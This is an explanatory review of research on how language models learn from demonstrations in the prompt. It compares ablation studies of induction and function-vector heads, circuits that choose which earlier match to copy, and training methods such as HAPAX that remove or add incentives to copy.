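When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but kept the top function-vector heads, models with more than a billion parameters lost about as much accuracy as when random heads were removed. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still reduced accuracy greatly. They conclude that few-shot accuracy depends mainly on function-vector heads, and that much of the apparent importance of induction heads came from heads that act as both types.

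The exclusion protects only the top 2 percent of heads for carrying task information, so the ablation can still remove heads that rank just below them. Removing those heads could itself have lowered accuracy, so the small loss is more convincing, since accuracy fell barely more than with random removal.

The results are less clear for the smallest model, Pythia-70M, where the two kinds of ablation had similar effects on few-shot accuracy. But this model has only 48 heads, so ablating 2 percent removes about one, and its function-vector scores are very low. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that it may be too small to develop function-vector heads.

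They also checked whether the selected heads encode the task by adding function vectors to prompts with shuffled answers, as Todd and colleagues had done. This restored most of the lost accuracy in most models, but not in Pythia-2.8B. They suspect that its heads are too narrow, with 80 dimensions each instead of the 128 common in models of similar size, but they did not train another model to test this.

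### Two measures of in-context learning

Yin and Steinhardt think their conclusion differs from that of Olsson and colleagues mainly because the two studies used different measures. When they repeated the ablations on ordinary text and measured the token-loss difference, the order reversed. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this difference more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed in larger models.

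The measures could give different results. By the 500th token of a novel, a character's name may have appeared ten times. A model can lower its loss by copying the rest of the name when its first token reappears, without inferring any task. To name capitals from demonstrations, the model has to infer the task and produce an answer that isn't in the prompt.

The token-loss difference can also change for reasons unrelated to using a long context. For example, it falls if a model gets better at predicting the 50th token but not the 500th. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, studied three models with up to 3 billion parameters. During training, few-shot performance improved while the token-loss difference fell, because predictions early in the text improved more than later ones.

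In Yin and Steinhardt's smallest models, removing either kind of head affected the token-loss difference no more than removing random heads. This fits poorly with earlier causal evidence from Olsson and colleagues, who found that induction heads contribute to the token-loss difference in small models, including some with feed-forward blocks. The cause of the discrepancy is uncertain because the two groups used different models and different ways of removing heads, and the exclusion step may matter more when a model has few heads.

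### Why the studies still disagree

Crosbie and Shutova also measured few-shot accuracy, so the choice of measure can't explain why they found such large losses. Some of the induction heads they removed may also have been function-vector heads, which they did not exclude, and this could explain the losses. But they removed only about ten heads from Llama-3-8B in the 1 percent condition. In the twelve models that Yin and Steinhardt studied, the top 2 percent of induction heads included few of the top function-vector heads, and usually none. If Llama-3-8B is similar, at most one or two of the ten heads were top function-vector heads.

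The tasks may explain more of the disagreement. Most of the 19 tasks in Yin and Steinhardt's tests come from a collection by Todd and colleagues, which includes tasks like naming capitals, where the model can use what it learned in training. The label "Foo", by contrast, is connected to fruit or animals only through the examples in the prompt. A model can solve such a task directly by looking up similar pairs and copying their label, so removing the heads that do this should hurt performance considerably.

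Other results fit this explanation. When Cho and colleagues kept Llama-3-8B from copying demonstration labels, it lost more than half of the accuracy it had gained from the demonstrations on text classification. Removing the entrainment heads in Llama-3.1-8B did not affect simple translation, but those heads seemed to matter a little for learning made-up pairings. The decisive experiment would be to repeat the "Foo" and "Bar" tasks with the function-vector heads protected.

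Removing induction heads probably hurts performance only a little when the model just has to recognize a familiar task, but a lot when the prompt introduces a new code or label. This makes ablation a problematic fix for copying errors, because a user may want the model to follow the prompt when its labels are flipped or arbitrary.

### From copying to carrying the task

Function-vector heads may need induction in order to develop. Yin and Steinhardt examined the seven Pythia models at eight points in training. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, whereas function-vector heads appeared after about 16,000 and strengthened gradually until the end. Few-shot accuracy began to rise around the time the induction heads appeared and kept rising.

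Many heads that ended up carrying function vectors had first behaved like induction heads. Their induction scores rose early, then fell as their function-vector scores rose. The researchers found no head that changed in the other direction.

Yin and Steinhardt propose that induction is a stepping stone, and that a head first learns to copy and then moves on to representing the task, which is more effective. They also consider that function-vector heads may combine induction with another mechanism, in which case their induction scores would fall only because their attention becomes more varied. The ablations count against this second explanation, because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still did a lot of damage to in-context learning. The stepping-stone explanation is also incomplete, because some function-vector heads never had high induction scores.

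Removing copying heads from a trained model cannot show whether in-context learning needed them to develop, because a head may be essential earlier in training and unnecessary by the end. Researchers have therefore also tried to discourage copying during training.

Kapl and colleagues give another example of how training affects the division of labor. They compared an ordinary network of 36 layers and about 3 billion parameters with two networks that reuse layers. The grown model starts with four layers and reaches 36 by repeatedly duplicating some of them, and each copy then trains separately. The looped model passes the text through one block of eight layers twice, so it has only 28 distinct layers. All three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens.

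Duplication spread copying from the prompt through the grown model. Its twelve strongest induction heads at the end of training descended from four heads in the original four-layer network. Ten of the twelve came from two of those four, which already showed strong induction before the first duplication.

The researchers then repeated the ablations with the exclusion step. In all three models, removing function-vector heads lowered few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, and the reverse was true for the token-loss difference. This extends Yin and Steinhardt's main result to models trained in new ways. But when the researchers removed larger shares of the induction heads, both measures fell more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary model.

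The effect on ordinary text also depended on token position. With 9 percent of heads removed, the damage from losing function-vector heads leveled off after the early tokens, while the damage from losing induction heads kept growing. Losing induction heads eventually did more damage in the grown and looped models, but in the ordinary model, losing function-vector heads did more damage throughout the 4,096 tokens.

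The few-shot ablation may understate what induction heads contribute. Kapl and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs only at the end of the prompt and while the model generated its answer, so any work the heads did earlier in the prompt, such as connecting an example with its label, remained intact. On ordinary text, by contrast, the ablation covered every position. Each language model also had only one training run, so some differences between models could be due to chance.

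The grown and looped models gained more from additional context than the ordinary one, and the grown model scored about 7 points higher on math word problems with eight demonstrations. Relying more on induction heads therefore need not make a model worse overall. It might still make the model more prone to copying errors, but testing that would require prompts where the copied answer is wrong.

### Choosing which match to copy

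The same token often has several continuations in a prompt. Suppose a text links San Antonio with the Alamo and San Francisco with the Golden Gate Bridge, then continues, "After seeing the Alamo I realized how much I liked San". A basic induction head finds both earlier occurrences of "San", but its matching doesn't favor "Antonio" over "Francisco". If it copies both equally, the rest of the model determines which one is predicted.

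Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, studied how models make this choice. They mainly tested three Qwen2.5 models from 2024 with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. In a simplified version of their task, the model sees three blocks, "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a", repeated in random order. The token "c" is followed by "a" in the second block and by "b" in the third, so predicting the token after "c" depends on which block it is in.

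Induction heads in early layers attended to the possible continuations more or less indiscriminately. As the prompt went on, some heads in later layers came to attend to the continuation from the right kind of block. Qwen2.5-1.5B showed the same difference on ordinary sentences like the one about San Antonio.

When the researchers set all induction heads to zero, the two smaller models fell to chance on the block sequences, and the largest did much worse than before. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. The drop is much larger than the one Yin and Steinhardt found, but these sequences consist of arbitrary tokens, so function-vector heads have no familiar task to supply.

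To find out where the late heads get their information, Saanum and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict from each head's output whether the current block was the same as the previous one. For some heads, which the researchers call context-matching heads, the classifiers were right more than 90 percent of the time. One of these heads, in layer 13 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, always attends to the token just before, as a previous-token head does. Another attends to several preceding tokens.

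The researchers then switched off the head in layer 13 and observed an induction head in the next layer. The induction head still attended mostly to tokens that had followed the current token earlier in the text, but it lost almost all of its preference for the correct block. Removing all the strong context-matching heads sharply reduced the accuracy of all three models, while removing random heads did much less harm.

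A model can begin to copy the wrong word even if its induction heads haven't changed. The head in layer 14 kept copying after the ablation, but it no longer had the information it needed to choose between matches. Removing that head would prevent some wrong copies, but also the right ones. Restoring the missing information would be a better fix, as it was in GPT-2 medium's color task, where the inhibition heads worked once they attended to the right words.

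In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) instead distinguish heads that copy individual tokens from heads that copy the meaning of whole words. Models need the token-copying heads to repeat nonsense, and they use the meaning-copying heads for tasks such as translating a word. When the researchers removed the token-copying heads, the models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have repeated exactly.

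The paraphrases suggest that removing token-copying heads can stop a model from repeating the prompt word for word, even though the prompt's content still influences its output. If a prompt contains a false claim, the model might still repeat it in other words. The standard prefix-matching score uses sequences of random tokens, which have no meaning as phrases, so it would tend to detect heads that copy tokens and could miss heads that copy meaning.

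### Where false induction heads fit in

The false induction heads in GPT-J don't clearly belong to either main group, standard induction heads or function-vector heads. They sit in late layers and attend to the labels of inputs in the same class, while standard induction heads tend to sit in early and middle layers and need only a matching token. In these respects, false induction heads look more like function-vector heads, which usually sit somewhat deeper than standard induction heads and also attend to the answers in demonstrations.

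Two results suggest that the five heads serve a different function from function-vector heads. Removing the five heads hardly affected accuracy with correct labels, whereas removing function-vector heads usually greatly reduces it. The five heads also push the model toward the particular label they attend to. A function vector is more general, since the model can use it to name a country's capital even when the prompt contains no demonstrations.

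False induction heads may more closely resemble the late induction heads that use context to choose what to copy. The head that Olsson and colleagues found in their 13-billion-parameter model attends to the labels of earlier pairs of the same kind, almost exactly as a false induction head does, but the labels in its prompt were correct. The late heads in Saanum and colleagues' models likewise ignore matches from the wrong context. The heads in both studies also pass the standard test on repeated random tokens. On this view, false induction heads are context-sensitive induction heads that cause errors when the best match has a wrong label.

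Yin and Steinhardt compare function-vector heads only with standard induction heads, so their overlap figures do not show whether Halawi and colleagues' five heads include any function-vector heads. GPT-J would be a good model for a direct comparison, because both the five heads and Todd and colleagues' ten function-vector heads come from it. If the two sets share any heads, removing the five should also impair tasks such as naming capitals, a loss that would not have shown up in Halawi and colleagues' 14 classification datasets.

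## Training models with less incentive to copy

A language model might never develop strong induction heads if copying didn't help it during training, and researchers could then test whether it still learned tasks from demonstrations. Şahin and colleagues tried this in a study first posted in November 2025 as *In-Context Learning Without Copying* and since revised. They call their method HAPAX, after *hapax legomenon*, the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text.

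In ordinary training, a model predicts every token of a text, and its weights change to lower the average loss. HAPAX leaves a token out of this average if the same token has already followed the same predecessor in the text:

leave out token j if, for some earlier position i, token i − 1 = token j − 1 and token i = token j

In the sentence "the red door faced the red gate and the red door was locked", with each word as one token, HAPAX leaves three words out of the training loss. These are the second and third "red", because "red" has already followed "the", and the second "door", because "door" has already followed "red". The other ten words count, including every "the", because no two follow the same word. The omitted words stay in the model's input, so it can still use them for later predictions.

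"Gate" and "was" also count toward the loss. An induction head would wrongly predict "door" instead of "gate" and "faced" instead of "was". A token counts only if it has never followed its predecessor earlier in the text, so repeating what came after the predecessor last time is always a mistake where a prediction counts. HAPAX therefore removes the reward for copying and also trains the model to avoid it.

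### How much copying remains

Şahin and colleagues trained two billion-parameter models from scratch, one in the ordinary way and one with HAPAX. They used the Pythia settings for both and trained each on 41.7 billion tokens of the Pile over 19,900 steps. HAPAX left 31.7 percent of these tokens out of the loss. To measure copying, they gave each model 25 random tokens, repeated the first 24, and checked whether it predicted the last one.

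After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model was right 93.7 percent of the time and the HAPAX model 13.3 percent. The HAPAX model had learned from fewer predictions, so the researchers also trained a third model with the same number of tokens left out at random. It scored 93.5 percent, so the drop comes from which tokens HAPAX leaves out, not how many.

The HAPAX model regained some copying ability later in training. Its accuracy was 86 percent lower than the ordinary model's at step 5,000 but only 66 percent lower at the end. Its accuracy at repeating passages of natural text, however, fell as training continued.

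A stricter version also omits near matches, such as "National" with and without a leading space, which the model represents similarly. It omits 52.5 percent of the tokens, and its copying accuracy is 89 percent lower than the ordinary model's.

Şahin and colleagues had earlier tried two other ways to prevent copying. They first added a penalty for the attention pattern of induction heads. This lowered the prefix-matching scores, but the model learned to copy by attending to a neighboring position instead. Then, in a model with 160 million parameters, they reset the weights of every head whose score passed 0.3, but the model developed three times as many induction heads as usual. Both methods left the reward for copying in place, so the researchers changed the loss instead.

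### Leaving the answer out of the demonstrations

The main test covers 34 abstractive tasks with five demonstrations each. The collection by Todd and colleagues supplies 26 of them, and the other eight involve translating a word into English. By definition, the answer to an abstractive task isn't in the prompt, but some of these tasks have so few possible answers that the right one often appears there anyway. In one task, the model must name the instrument a musician plays, and there are four possible answers. If all four were equally common, the right one would appear in at least one of the five demonstrations 76 percent of the time.

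Şahin and colleagues therefore also ran a target-excluded test, in which no demonstration has the same answer as the test question. If the answer is "guitar", for example, none of the five musicians in the demonstrations plays the guitar. The table shows average accuracy in percent at the end of training.

| Tasks | Ordinary model: standard | Ordinary model: target excluded | HAPAX: standard | HAPAX: target excluded |
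|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and word length (8) | 28.6 | 25.7 | 27.3 | 31.7 |
| Word forms, synonyms, antonyms (4) | 30.3 | 30.3 | 39.8 | 39.9 |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 12.4 | 18.8 | 21.4 |
| Translation (8) | 4.3 | 4.3 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| Classifying sentences or passages (3) | 39.2 | 4.7 | 9.4 | 18.1 |
| All 34 | 20.6 | 15.1 | 19.5 | 22.1 |

The ordinary model's average fell from 20.6 to 15.1 percent, so more than a quarter of its standard score depended on having the answer in the prompt. Its accuracy fell from 23.9 percent to zero on the instrument task but stayed at about 30 percent on naming capitals, where the answer rarely appears in the demonstrations. A standard few-shot score can therefore overstate how well a model produces new answers.

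The lower score is also an imperfect measure of ability. In a task with two labels, leaving out the right one means that all five demonstrations have the other label. For example, a negative film review follows five positive ones, and the prompt never shows that "negative" is a possible answer. The ordinary model got only 2.7 percent of these reviews right, far below the 50 percent expected from guessing between the two labels. Copying a label from the demonstrations always gives the wrong answer in this test, so part of the drop comes from errors that the choice of demonstrations encouraged.

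The bias is reversed for the HAPAX model. Its training loss included a token only if that token had not appeared earlier in the text after the same preceding token. Likewise, the correct answer in the target-excluded test has not yet appeared after the colon or other mark that precedes each answer. A model that has learned to avoid repetition therefore has an advantage in this test and a disadvantage in the standard one.

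This effect can be strong, as a larger pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters shows. The HAPAX model in this pair classified only 28.8 percent of reviews correctly in the standard test, where both labels usually appear in the prompt, but 86.7 percent when the demonstrations left out the right label. Easier reviews can't explain so large a gap. Most likely the model avoids labels it has already seen, which lowers its score when one of them is right and raises it when they are all wrong.

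The results for tasks with many possible answers are better evidence that abstractive ability can develop with little copying. In the target-excluded test, the HAPAX model with a billion parameters named 42.3 percent of capitals correctly, compared with 30.7 percent for the ordinary model. The task covers nearly 200 countries, so avoiding the five capitals in the demonstrations hardly narrows down the answer. The stricter version, which could barely copy, still got 29.1 percent. On most tasks, the models also did better with five demonstrations than with one, so they must have learned something from the prompt.

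HAPAX also did better than the ordinary model on plurals (76.6 percent versus 63.9) and past tenses (78.2 percent versus 55.3). As with the models that Ali and colleagues pruned, it may be better at inferring the task or just less likely to repeat an answer from the demonstrations. Şahin and colleagues don't report how many of the ordinary model's wrong answers were copies, a number that would help decide between these explanations.

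The timing also counts against the idea that a model must first become good at copying. Both models' target-excluded scores began to rise at about the same point in training, although only the ordinary model had gone through a sudden growth of induction heads. HAPAX lacked the usual jump in the token-loss difference. The ordinary model also lacked it on tokens that copying cannot predict, which suggests that the jump mostly reflects copying.

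### What the training costs

The HAPAX model falls furthest behind the ordinary model on extractive tasks, where the answer appears in the prompt. The two models' scores differed by a statistically significant amount on 24 of 28 such tasks, and the ordinary model did better on 23 of those 24. When asked to repeat the first of three listed words, the ordinary model scored 94.9 percent and the HAPAX model 19.1 percent, which is worse than picking one of the three at random. When asked to find a person's name in a sentence, the ordinary model scored 72.0 percent and the HAPAX model 19.9 percent.

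Some of these losses are surprising because the masking rule doesn't directly target this kind of repetition. In "pen cloud window:", the answer "pen" repeats an earlier word, but normally follows a different token the second time, so HAPAX would still count it. The training seems to have weakened the model's use of earlier text more broadly than the rule requires. Performance hardly dropped on a few tasks, such as picking out the color from a list of three words.

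HAPAX also makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text. After 5,000 steps, its loss on text held back from training was 3.76, compared with 2.67 for the ordinary model and 2.70 for the one with random omissions. If the whole difference came from the omitted kind of token, the HAPAX model would typically give such a token about a thirtieth of the probability the ordinary model does. At the end of training, its loss was slightly lower than the ordinary model's on tokens that copying can't predict, so the damage seems concentrated in repeated text.

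The effect on generated text looks more favorable. Şahin and colleagues had each model continue 100 passages for up to 128 tokens, and GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, rated the results as not fluent, somewhat fluent or fluent. It rated 84 percent of the ordinary model's continuations as not fluent. In the examples, the ordinary model soon began to repeat itself, while the HAPAX model produced connected stories.

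Şahin and colleagues report that HAPAX produced somewhat fluent text "70% more times", which could mean an increase of 70 percentage points or a relative increase of 70 percent. The first would make most of its texts at least somewhat fluent, while the second would leave most of them not fluent. The researchers also don't report how the models chose each token. If they used greedy decoding, that could account for many of the ordinary model's loops. Still, the result fits the evidence that repetition in training text contributes to loops.

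All these models are weak by current standards. Neither of the billion-parameter models got more than 3 percent right on antonyms, synonyms or translating Polish words. Scores this low make it hard to tell whether copying matters for a task or the model hasn't learned the task. Training was also short, ending at step 19,900, soon after the point at which function-vector heads first appeared in the Pythia models that Yin and Steinhardt studied.

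The main comparison rests on one training run per method. Two more pairs of runs, with other random seeds, a different number format and different hardware, showed the same general patterns over 18,000 steps. Results from models with 2.8 billion parameters are also consistent with the main result. When the demonstrations left out the answer, the ordinary model's score fell from 23.0 to 18.4 percent, while the HAPAX model's rose from 25.2 to 30.3 percent. Part of that rise comes from tasks like the film reviews, where avoiding repetition is enough to raise the score.

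### The heads that remain

In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 attention heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8 at some point in training. In the HAPAX model, only one did, and its score rose gradually over 1,800 steps.

Even the remaining heads often don't copy. Şahin and colleagues took the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in each model and measured how removing each one changed the probability of the token to be copied. Six of the ten had been lowering that probability in the HAPAX model, compared with two in the ordinary model. These six heads have the high prefix-matching scores typical of induction heads but behave more like the copy-suppressing heads in GPT-2 small. One would expect this from training in which copying is wrong at every position that counts toward the loss.

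Some of the remaining attention pattern may come from a model's initial random weights. The researchers took the output of an early layer from the ordinary model at step 5,000, which contained information about each token's predecessor, and inserted it into the untrained model. The highest prefix-matching score in later layers rose from 0.076 to 0.122, and the heads whose scores rose included two of the HAPAX model's three strongest. The increase is small, but it shows that some heads have a slight bias toward this pattern before any training.

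Function-vector heads still developed under HAPAX, and removing them still harmed performance on abstractive tasks. Removing the top two previous-token heads, which supply induction heads with information, reduced the ordinary model's accuracy to almost zero. It did less damage to the HAPAX model, whose processing seems to be spread over more heads.

Because some copying remained, HAPAX can't show that a model can learn abstractive tasks without any induction. A little copying early in training might be enough to help function-vector heads develop. The results are still evidence against the stronger claim that these abilities depend on strong induction heads or their sudden appearance.

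### Adding text that rewards copying

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested whether copying is the main limit on in-context learning. If it is, more practice at copying should help, so they added artificial repetition to the training text. Each added snippet consists of 20 random tokens, a space and the same 20 tokens again. In a second version the repeated tokens are in reverse order, and in a third the order is forward or reverse at random.

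The researchers trained models with 130 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters on the Pile. At the start of training, a snippet came before half of the natural texts, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end. Models of the same size used the same amount of computation, so the snippets replaced some natural text.

The few-shot test used 19 tasks with ten demonstrations each, such as capitalizing a word, naming the next item in a series or choosing the first word in a list. Sabry and Belz then removed the head with the highest induction score from every layer and compared the effect with that of removing one random head per layer. One head per layer is 4 to 8 percent of all heads in these models, although they describe it as the top 2 percent. The table gives average accuracy in percent and the relative change after each ablation.

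| Model size and training text | Intact accuracy | Change without induction heads | Change without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million, natural text only | 5.3 | −22.6% | +17.0% |
| 130 million, with forward copies | 4.1 | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 500 million, natural text only | 9.6 | −14.6% | −4.2% |
| 500 million, with forward copies | 7.8 | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion, natural text only | 20.0 | −19.5% | −4.0% |
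| 1 billion, with forward copies | 15.2 | −14.5% | −2.6% |

The extra practice didn't improve in-context learning. Models trained with forward copies scored lower than models trained on natural text at every size. Models trained on the mixed version scored slightly higher than the natural-text models at 500 million parameters (10.4 percent) but lower at 1 billion (14.9 percent). On 14 standard benchmarks, all versions scored about the same, but many scores were close to chance, so the benchmarks were unlikely to show a difference.

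The snippets strengthened induction at the two smaller model sizes, where strong induction heads appeared in earlier layers and were slightly more numerous. At 1 billion parameters, however, the model trained only on natural text had higher early peaks and more heads with a positive induction score (12, compared with 6 in the forward-copy version). The measurements therefore don't support Sabry and Belz's conclusion that the snippets reliably increased induction. Because the natural-text model was also more accurate, the largest gap in accuracy, which occurred at this size, doesn't show that stronger induction fails to help.

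Those heads explain only part of the gap. Without them, the largest natural-text model would still score about 16.1 percent, more than the intact model trained with forward copies. The version trained with reversed copies did about as badly (14.7 percent), though it never developed heads for copying backward. Since the direction of the copies made little difference, the loss of natural text is a likelier cause than anything the models learned from the snippets. Sabry and Belz mention this possibility. The snippets also made ordinary text harder to predict, raising perplexity from 14.1 to 14.9 at the largest size and from 21.8 to 25.8 at the smallest.

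Sabry and Belz interpret the ablations to mean that training on natural text creates a few induction heads that the model depends on, while training on the snippets creates spare copies of them. The natural-text models did lose the largest share of their accuracy at all three sizes. But in the smallest model, removing random heads raised accuracy by 17 percent, or less than one percentage point, which shows how unreliable relative changes are when scores are this low. Shuffling the answers among the demonstrations didn't lower that model's accuracy either, so at this size the test hardly measures learning from examples.

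Neither study tested its models on prompts with consistently wrong labels, false statements or distracting sentences. Şahin and colleagues have published their models' weights, so other researchers could run these tests. The film reviews suggest that the tests should include prompts where the copied answer is right, because a model trained with HAPAX might make fewer copying errors but still fail to repeat a correct label.
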